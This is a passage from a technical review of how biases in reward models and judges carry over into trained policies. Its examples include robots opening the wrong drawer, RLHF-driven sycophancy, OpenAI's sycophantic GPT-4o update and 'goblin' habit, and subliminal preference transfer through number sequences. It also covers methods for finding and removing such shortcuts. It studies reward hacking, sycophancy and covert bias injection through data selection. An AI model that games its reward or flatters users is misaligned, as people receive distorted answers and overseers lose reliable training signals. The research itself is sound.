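| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear even though its size is uncertain. The policies succeeded in at most a fifth of the trials, and a more capable policy with fewer low-scoring failures might shift less toward the wrong drawer.

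### Predicting the failure before training

The growth rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. They used a second task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its color. If the robot picked up the cube in one position more often, it would pick up the cube in the other position less often, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes, not between stacking the decoy and the average attempt.

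Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position. When the decoy was in that position and nearly matched the target's color, decoy stacks received an average score of .67 and target stacks .55. The researchers predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in this arrangement but not in two others.

| Arrangement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
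|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys in different episodes | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Swapping the two cubes was enough to turn a harmful reward into a useful one. In the second arrangement, task success reached 88%, although the judge still couldn't reliably distinguish the cubes. Its score for position happened to lead the policy to the correct cube.

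All three predictions held, but the third required more than the basic formula. The formula, applied separately to each decoy color, predicted that the robot would choose the near-red decoy more often. The researchers instead assumed that the policy would make one choice of position for both colors, and this version predicted the actual result. They had fixed the prediction before training, so they didn't fit it to the outcome. Still, a developer who misjudges which outcomes compete could make an incorrect prediction even with accurate scores.

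The rule's prediction was right in all nine studies with full policy training, including tests of a corrected reward. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training. The rule predicted the direction of a change better than its size. In the first drawer study, reweighting the starting policy's attempts predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Training can also produce new behavior, which reweighting cannot predict because it only changes how common existing behavior is.

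In simpler experiments, a policy could choose only among 24 fixed starting points for its movements, which makes the formula nearly exact. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, so a biased judge didn't always produce a biased policy. Some of these runs also reached the point where the wrong outcome has the highest scores. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

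### Scoring a corrected picture

Luo and colleagues also changed the reward without retraining the judge. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, re-rendered the video frames and had Robometer score them. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer as it was at the start, so opening it earned no credit.

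On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the overall average of .27. The average score of successes barely changed, from .64 to .61. As the growth rule therefore predicted, the problem disappeared. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

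Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not fix the problem, so the reset was responsible for the fix. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes on the drawer task to 25 of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes.

The correction requires a simulator and a list of the objects the instruction names. It also wouldn't catch a robot that moves the right object to the wrong place, since the reset leaves that object where it is.

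*CriticHack* shows that a judge's error can carry over to the policy, but it doesn't trace Robometer's error to a particular labeling rule. Luo and colleagues suspect the training data caused the error and recommend adding recordings of the same action on a different object. Time-derived labels may have contributed, since opening any drawer looks like steady progress. But RoboReward-8B learned from different labels and made the same mistake, and vision-language models are known to be weak at spatial terms such as "middle". Separating these causes would take an experiment like the one by Nie and colleagues, with judges that differ only in their labels.

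### From biased labels to a more agreeable chatbot

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) connects the labels to the growth rule mathematically. The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Some responses agree with the user and others correct the mistake.

For each pair with one response of each kind, let P be the probability that a labeler prefers the agreeing one. If the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, the average reward for agreeing is higher than for correcting exactly when

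average of log(P / (1 − P)) > 0.

Light optimization against that reward then makes the policy agree more often.

The average of these log-odds can favor a different kind of response than a simple count of wins does. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections with a probability of 55% but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 5% of the time. The log-odds are about +0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.11. The average reward therefore favors correction, even though agreement is the more likely winner in nine of the ten comparisons. Strong optimization would favor whichever kind of response has the highest individual scores, so a few exceptional responses can matter more than the average.

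The size of the effect also depends on how often the starting policy agrees with false claims. For the same difference in reward, a policy that agrees about half the time can shift much more than one that almost never agrees, because the latter produces few such responses to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then used best-of-N selection with a standard chatbot, larger values of N made the selected answers more sycophantic on the prompts where the rewards favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

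This confirms the predicted direction for selection, without retraining the policy. The researchers didn't train reward models on labels with different amounts of bias, so the step from labels to reward is supported by the mathematics but not by an experiment. They conjecture that the bias arises when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt and prefer the response that repeats it. If so, independent labelers would produce less sycophantic reward models, which could be tested.

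They also suggest that feedback from rules or from other models might avoid human biases. But the general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred sycophantic answers more often than people did. Replacing human labelers with such models could therefore make the bias worse.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

When chatbot users rate responses, the person who wrote the prompt is also the labeler. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

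OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

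A hypothetical example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a correction gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.4 from the user-rating signal, while an agreeable falsehood gets 0.8 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Correction | Agreeable falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The order reverses once the ratings have a weight of about 29%. Under the growth rule, the falsehood can become more common even at a lower weight if the policy's other responses score low enough.

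OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations didn't measure sycophancy, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding errors in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well.

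This case is weaker evidence about the cause than the robot experiments are, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

### A verbal habit that spread

OpenAI later traced a bias further, from a reward to a policy and then into the next model's training data. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

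OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Investigators compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with those words higher.

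Even a small bonus can make a rare phrase several times more common. If a phrase appears in 0.1% of responses and raises the score by 0.1, then with β = 0.05 the formula multiplies its frequency by about exp(2), or 7.4. The phrase would still appear in fewer than one response in a hundred, so a developer reading a few dozen samples would probably miss it.

The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the personality was off. The simple formula doesn't predict that, because it treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another.

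The habit could also spread through training data, because developers reuse a model's responses to train later models. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. It had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before investigators found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

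This account is more convincing than the one about sycophancy because it compares outputs for the same task. But it doesn't include retraining without the reward, and it doesn't explain why the reward favored creature words.

### Preferences passed through number sequences

A text search can reveal a preference for a particular word, such as "goblin". *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference through labels for text unrelated to it.

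They used two copies of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the policy and one as the judge. The policy, which had no special instructions, continued lists of numbers in five different ways. The judge received a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that told it to love a certain animal, such as cats. For each list, the researchers calculated

score = log P(list with the cat prompt) − log P(list with a neutral prompt),

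where P is the probability that the judge assigned to the list. They marked the highest-scoring continuation as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trained the policy on up to 30,000 such pairs with DPO. A second version of the policy trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

Finally, they asked both versions 50 differently worded questions, each asking them to pick a favorite animal from five options. The table shows how far each version's preference for the target animal shifted relative to a control policy trained on labels from a neutral judge. The paper gives no unit for these shifts, but they are presumably percentage points of probability.

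| Judge's favorite animal | Original labels | Swapped labels | Difference | Questions on which the original-label policy preferred the animal more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

Labels on meaningless numbers shifted the policy's stated preference in the expected direction for cats and lions, but had hardly any effect for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge may have had a weaker preference for pandas to begin with, but they didn't establish this.

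They describe the label as carrying one bit per pair, because it records only which list won. But the judge's scores also determined which two of the five lists entered the dataset, and choosing a winner and a loser from five can convey up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The comparison with the swapped version controls for this selection, because both policies saw exactly the same lists. The difference between them therefore comes from the one bit that records which list won.

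Training a policy only to imitate the chosen or rejected lists had much smaller effects than DPO for cats and lions, with differences of 1.22 and 2.26. For pandas the difference was 1.35, about the same as with DPO. A second round of imitation, in which the trained policies wrote new lists for the judge, increased the three differences to 1.92, 3.72 and 1.92. With DPO, a second round reduced the differences to 8.24, 9.58 and 0.18. The paper's general claim that the signal grows over repeated rounds therefore holds for imitation but not for DPO, which had the largest effects.

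The main experiment also measured the judge's preference in an unusual way. The researchers took the judge's internal probabilities and subtracted those from the neutral version, which isolates the influence of the cat prompt very precisely. Developers usually ask the judge which of two lists is better.

When the same judge instead chose between two lists in the usual way, the effect no longer followed the judge's preference. The policy trained on the original labels preferred the target animal more than the swapped-label policy did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The 0% result means the labels influenced the policy in the opposite direction from the one intended. When the judge was fine-tuned to favor the animal and also had the system prompt, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%, respectively. These results are too inconsistent to show that an ordinary text-based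 judge would pass on its preferences this way.

Using two copies of the same model may also have helped, since both start with the same associations between numbers and animals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which used a different method, suggests that a shared model isn't always necessary. The researchers started with about 740,000 existing preference pairs. They used a small Olmo 2 model to measure how much a prompt describing a trait, such as sycophancy, raised the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, and kept 25,000 pairs with high scores.

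DPO training on those pairs increased sycophancy in every policy tested, including models other than the one that had selected the pairs. It did so more than training on randomly selected pairs from the same dataset. A similar experiment increased misaligned behavior. In earlier research on this method, the selected pairs appeared unrelated to the trait. Selection left the labels unchanged, so a developer could introduce such a bias just by choosing which pairs to keep.

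## Finding shortcuts in labels and judges

OpenAI traced the goblins in a finished chatbot back to the reward that had encouraged them. Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a policy. The labels are the easiest place to start, because checking them doesn't require a trained judge.

### Counting features in the labels

For this test, a developer needs a set of preference pairs and a list of suspected features. For each feature, the developer keeps only the pairs in which one reply has it and the other doesn't, then counts how often the reply with the feature won.

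Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, only the chosen reply has a list in 200 and only the rejected reply has one in 100. In the other 700, both replies have a list or neither does, so those pairs can't show whether the labels favor lists. The reply with the list was therefore chosen in 200 of the 300 relevant pairs, or 67%. With 300 pairs, chance alone would rarely move that figure more than about 6 points from 50%.

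Bharadwaj and colleagues got their 65.5% figure for lists this way. For length, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which the longer reply won 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets.

The count covers only features that someone thought to list. It also doesn't show whether annotators liked a feature itself or something that came with it.

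### Predicting labels from part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a predictor that lacks information needed to judge quality. If it still predicts the labels well, the labels contain cues that a judge could use instead of quality.

The method is well known from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier did far better than always guessing the most common label, although the task makes no sense without the premise. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit each label, and the classifier could use their wording to predict the labels.

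For preference pairs, a developer can train several blind predictors and test them on held-out pairs. The accuracies below are invented examples for a dataset on which an ordinary judge gets 78%.

| What the predictor receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length of each reply | 62% |
| Name of the model that wrote each reply | 70% |
| Both replies, without the prompt | 74% |

Length alone scores 12 points above guessing and the ordinary judge scores 28 points above, so a judge could get a good part of its accuracy from length. The 74% for the predictor without the prompt is harder to interpret, because that predictor can also pick up real quality. Some replies are visibly bad whatever the question was, for instance because they contradict themselves.

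The clock-only program in the robot tests is the same kind of blind predictor. When pairs are labeled by model size, a predictor given the generators' names scores 100% by design, so it is more useful to test how well a predictor does with length or formatting in place of the names.

Labels can still contain shortcuts when a blind predictor, which sees only part of the input, scores low. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) trained a hypothesis-only model that reached 70.10% accuracy. Adding a single word from the premise raised accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone could not. A blind predictor can't find cues like these because they depend on both parts of the input. It would also miss the word-overlap shortcut in pairs made with altered prompts.

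A high score doesn't prove that the judge uses a shortcut either. A later paper makes this objection in its title, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). A model that receives the whole input may use it properly even if it could have taken a shortcut. Developers have to test the judge itself to find out whether it does.

### Rewriting a reply and rewriting it back

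Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites of each answer, so that both versions showed the rewriter's habits. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced this protocol and measured how much the second rewrite helps.

They tested the method on movie reviews with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words, only in reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, fixed typos without being asked. The table gives the reward model FsfairX's scores for two of the reviews.

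| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The estimated effect of starting with a vowel depends on which versions the developer compares:

- Comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 and 0, an average of −1.0.
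- Comparing each first rewrite with the version rewritten back gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

Only the double rewrite gives an estimate close to the correct value of zero. Across the full set of reviews, its estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the other two estimates got worse. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

In tests of real reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. That seems too strong as a general claim, because even with double rewrites, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the longer version far more often than people did.

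RATE assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. If the rewriter adds new facts whenever it lengthens a reply, the first assumption fails, and the credit the judge gives for those facts is counted as a preference for length. The test also can't show whether a preference is a mistake, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues had people compare the same versions. As with counting features in the labels, someone has to name the feature before it can be tested.

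### Letting a language model propose the features

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used language models both to propose features that a reward model might reward and to test them. It found that Skywork-Llama-8B gives higher scores to responses with extra spaces between words, a bias few people would think to test for. The model, which was also in the padded-math test, ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

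The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for the chatbot's opinion on politics:

1. Several models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers and scores, and suggests features that high-scoring answers share.
3. A rewriter produces versions of each answer with and without the feature. The reward model scores them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human reader, picks the one it prefers.
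4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and Claude likes least. A language model writes variations on them, and the cycle repeats.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but wins fewer than half of Claude's comparisons. The preference for extra spaces emerged over four rounds, after one sampled answer happened to contain a typo.

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | Share of comparisons won with Claude |
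|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor typos | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two features, so a search that stopped at the initial proposals would have missed this one. Longer searches found more than a single large round with the same total number of proposals, but Wang and colleagues ran each setup only once.

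The researchers searched 20 topics and ran a final test of 17 candidates from seven of them on new prompts, using three different models for the rewriting. Ten held up for both the reward model and Claude. One candidate, a quotation attributed to a named official, came from questions about events that never happened, which led them to test invented details in general. Adding plausible false details to an answer raised its reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley–Terry model, but Claude preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

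Some preferences depend on the topic. The reward model favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, so a test on general prompts can miss a bias that matters for one kind of request.

The search has trouble finding features that rarely appear in the sampled answers. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the first round was most likely to suggest the right feature if some answers had it and others didn't. The search also uses Claude as the reference, so it doesn't count biases that Claude shares and could easily overlook sycophancy.

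A policy may also never learn the judge's bias. Few chatbots put three spaces between words, so training would rarely have this behavior to reinforce. Scoring the starting policy's rollouts, as in the robot experiments, gives a better idea of which biases matter.

### Training a model to explain the scores

The evolutionary search starts over for each topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a given reward model's choices. The language model reads a prompt and two replies, and describes features that might have made one reply score higher, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

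An explanation can sound plausible and still be wrong, so He and colleagues test each one with two edits. A rewriter adds the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its score. The researchers then use DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests.

On 300 new pairs scored by FsfairX, 48.4% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's and 21.1% of those from an older method with a fixed list of features. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass both. The training clearly helped, but more than half of the trained explainer's suggestions still failed at least one test.

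The method compares original replies with single rewrites, so it lacks RATE's correction. Testing both the addition and removal of a feature gives some protection, because a rewriter that improves every reply makes the addition test easier to pass and the removal test harder. This doesn't help when the edit changes the substance of the reply. In one example, the prompt was a question about why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring reply was that they have wings. The suggested feature was answering directly before giving context. To add it, the rewriter opened the reply with a sentence stating that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Some of that gain could be due to the answer being more accurate rather than more direct.

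From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's details
- bringing in neighboring topics
- assertive phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

A list of standard features would include padding, but probably not invented confidence ranges.

### Sparse features of preference data

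A third way to find unnamed features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Verhoeven and colleagues trained one with up to 32 features, about four of them active per pair, on the differences between the two replies in each preference pair. GPT-5 described each feature after reading the pairs where that feature was strongest, and a smaller model checked the descriptions against other pairs.

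For PRISM, the features separated different kinds of pairs fairly well. Pairs that were easy for reward models typically had long, neutral replies that did what the user asked. Pairs for which the models' predictions remained uncertain after training often involved politically charged topics, where the better reply depends on the reader's views. For Community, whose paired replies come from the same model, the features were much harder to tell apart.

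Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had less success with this approach, which they tried before settling on their evolutionary search. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, doubted that their version would find unknown shortcuts across a large dataset without guidance, though they expected more computing power and better autoencoders to help.

### From a judge's behavior to its training pairs

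Developers who know that a judge has a bias may want to trace it to specific training pairs. *Patterning in Practice* estimates this with susceptibilities, which measure how a judge's behavior would change if one training pair counted slightly more.

The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which contains correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate styles. The model was right 87.6% of the time when the correct answer was more elaborate, but only 42.4% of the time when the incorrect answer was.

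To estimate the susceptibilities, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the model that still fit the training data well. For each copy, they recorded its loss on the hard comparisons, where style points to the wrong answer, and its loss on each training pair. The invented numbers below show the calculation for two training pairs, with each pair's loss given relative to the copy's average over all training pairs.

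| Copy | Loss on hard comparisons | Loss on pair A | Loss on pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

A pair's susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between its losses and the losses on the hard comparisons. It is about −0.007 for pair A and +0.007 for pair B. Copies that fit pair A better also do better on the hard comparisons, so giving pair A more weight should reduce the judge's reliance on style, while giving pair B more weight should increase it.

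One group of Skywork pairs offers a check on the method because its makers designed it to counter style bias. As expected, its average susceptibilities pointed away from style in every subject except programming. Another group, Magpie Ultra, pairs replies from a chat-trained model with replies from a model without that training. These pairs helped on the benchmark overall, but more on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones. This fits the concern that judges learn the generator's style from such pairs, but doesn't prove it.

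The strongest result concerns a side effect of correcting for style bias. The researchers used the susceptibilities to reweight the training pairs against this bias, then retrained the model. On harmless requests that a chatbot should answer, its accuracy in the easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Among the pairs that had lost weight, the researchers found 2,112 in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. They favor long replies, but a judge also learns from them that needless refusals are bad. When the researchers restored the weights of these pairs and retrained the model, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, which is much better evidence of the cause than a correlation would be.

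The method can trace only biases that a benchmark already measures. It also takes a lot of compute, since estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

### Relabeling the same data

Susceptibilities point to training pairs, not to the rule that labeled them. To test the rule itself, developers can relabel the same examples with another rule, retrain, and compare the resulting judges, much as proposed earlier for time-derived labels.

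Suppose a developer suspects that labels from a language model cause a length bias. The developer has people relabel the same pairs, trains three judges on each set of labels, and measures the effect of length with RATE. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Source of labels | Effect of length on the score, three training runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.38, 0.40, 0.42 | 0.40 |
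| People | 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 | 0.15 |

Judges trained on the same labels differ by at most 0.04, so the gap of 0.25 is unlikely to come from chance differences in training. The remaining 0.15 could reflect people's preference for longer replies, the choice of pairs or the model the judges started from.

The starting model has to be the same for both sets of labels. *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* compared ten open reward models and found that their values varied with the base model. Those built on Llama favored words related to "agency". *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also slightly favor replies from their own base model, regardless of which preference data they were trained on. Both sets of labels also have to cover the same pairs. If one rule discards close calls, the developer should remove those pairs from both training sets.

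An end-to-end version would also train a policy against each judge and check whether the shortcut appears in the policy's behavior. Several experiments described earlier cover part of this.

| Experiment | Change in the labels | Separate judge | Trained policy | Outcome compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | Language-model labels instead of Monte Carlo labels | Yes | No | Finding errors in solutions |
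| Geng and colleagues | GPT-4o labels instead of model size | No | Yes | Benchmark scores |
| Blank and colleagues | Chosen and rejected replies swapped | No | Yes | Sycophancy |
| Nie and colleagues | Event comparisons added to time-derived labels | Yes | Yes | Ranking moments in failed attempts, task success |

Nie and colleagues come closest, but they kept the time-derived labels, and higher task success doesn't show how much less the judge relied on elapsed time.

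### When two judges agree

Agreement between a judge and an existing one means little if they learned from related labels. A developer may be tempted to rely on this comparison because training new judges is expensive.

Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and they are right on 94% of those. If both learned to count words from the same flawed labels, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 80%, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a judgment is correct.

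Public reward models often share labels in this way. All four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested learned from Skywork, so their shared tolerance for jargon is closer to one observation than to four. Three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested came from one training pipeline, and all three made the same kind of error on padded math solutions. A developer who used one of these models to check another could easily mistake a shared error for evidence that the judgment was correct.

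Two judges trained on different data may still not be independent, since the same language model may have labeled both datasets or served as the starting point for both judges. Comparing them is more informative when the second set of labels comes from a source with different weaknesses, such as a program that checks the final answer. The comparison should also include pairs of replies in which the suspected shortcut favors the worse one.

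## Removing a shortcut and checking the result

A developer who finds a shortcut can change the judge's training data, edit the trained judge, or adjust its scores while the policy trains. Each approach can make the judge look better on a fixed set of examples. The effect on the policy is harder to predict because when one shortcut stops earning reward, training may favor another.

### Rewriting answers along one quality

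Developers have mostly corrected the time-derived labels used for robots, but with preference pairs they often keep the existing labels and add new pairs in which the shortcut does not predict the winner.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for removing shortcuts, called Crome. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that matter, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites the better of two answers to be worse in one of these qualities, and the worse answer to be better in one. The judge learns to prefer the better version of each answer.

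Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. For example, two answers about storing cooked rice are equally useless to someone who asked how to change a tire. If the judge scores the longer answer higher anyway, training pushes the two scores together, without anyone having to list the shortcuts in advance.

Rewritten answers, like other synthetic pairs, can carry traces of the model that wrote them. The ties offer some protection because they pair the same answers with an unrelated question, where the traces are still present but shouldn't affect the score. But these ties can't remove a shortcut such as counting the words an answer shares with the question, since neither answer shares many words with an unrelated question.

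The table compares judges all built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made with replies to other questions. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate of a policy trained by DPO on each judge's labels.

| Judge's training data | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy when the correct reply is at least 100 tokens shorter | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 81.2% | 63.5% | 52.4% |
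| RRM | 82.5% | 67.7% | 56.2% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 83.2% | 59.9% |

Crome made the judge much better at recognizing short correct replies, but the policy's replies were only 4% shorter than with the ordinary judge. Another method, ODIN, which trains separate scores for length and quality, cut the length of the policy's replies by almost half, but their adjusted win rate was only 41.5%. A large change in length is therefore poor evidence of success by itself.

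Srivastava and colleagues also tested the judge on edits that leave a reply's meaning intact. The method improved the judge's accuracy on 21 of 23 kinds of edit but reduced it by 31% when the edit appended code.

### Why a tie affects only the shortcut

Crome makes an ordinary pair into a tie by changing the question. Developers can also keep the question and make a tie from a short and a long version of the same answer. In training, each response is the winner half the time. If m is the gap between the judge's two scores, the average loss is

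−½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. Crome uses the same loss for its ties.

In the simple judge described earlier, the score gap is a weighted sum of the differences in accuracy and length. The responses in a tie are equally accurate, so the weight on accuracy drops out of the loss. The tie therefore pushes only on the weight for length, with a strength of

½ tanh(m/2) × (difference in length),

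where tanh(x) is close to x for small values and levels off at 1. Suppose the weight on length is 0.4. If one response is longer by one unit, m is 0.4 and the push is about 0.10. If it is longer by five units, m is 2 and the push is about 1.90, or 19 times as strong. When the judge already scores both responses equally, the push is zero.

Ordinary pairs move the weights in the opposite direction, so the final weights depend on the ratio of ties to ordinary pairs. The approximation used for the earlier weights gives these results if length varies as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs.

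| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on length | Weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The weight on accuracy rises because length contributes less to fitting the ordinary labels. Ties also move a negative weight toward zero. In the earlier example, balancing the average lengths of winners and losers produced a judge with a weight of -0.67 on length. Adding one tie per pair would change that weight to -0.29.

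### Choosing the most useful ties

Training on many ties takes extra computing power, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues looked for the ones that help most. Their simplest rule is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, have it score a pool of ties, and keep those with the largest score gaps. These ties change the model most during training. The changes also tend to be useful, because a large gap usually means that the responses differ in the shortcuts the model relies on most. If the differences between responses follow a bell curve with the same shape as in the training data, this rule is the best way to choose ties from the scores alone, at least for small amounts of tie training.

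They tested the rule by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with DPO on two tasks. One was a version of the earlier hotel task. In the other, the model chose between a safe and an unsafe reply, and the safe reply usually had more emojis in the training data. The test data reversed the link between shortcut and quality in both tasks.

| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with the 500 largest score gaps |
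|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. A rule that needs more computation, because it also estimates the direction of each tie's effect, did about as well on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task.

These tasks favor the method because the researchers knew exactly what the shortcuts were and could replace them without changing anything else. Making tied pairs that differ only in length is harder, because the longer reply may also explain more. Labeling such a pair a tie teaches the judge to ignore the extra explanation. The language-model experiments also trained policies directly, without a reward model, although a small simulated reward model showed similar gains.

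### Subtracting a direction from a trained judge

Developers can avoid retraining by editing the judge. A reward model first turns a reply into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Its last layer, the reward head, turns that list into a score. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a bias. For length, they averaged the hidden states of padded correct solutions and subtracted the average for concise ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a probe p, and the correction is

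corrected state = h − (p · h) p,

where h is the hidden state and p · h measures how far it extends along p. Suppose padding a reply moves its hidden state two units along p, and each unit adds 0.3 to the score. Padding then earns 0.6 before the correction and nothing afterward. But if correct answers also lie further along p than incorrect ones, the correction removes some of the credit for being correct.

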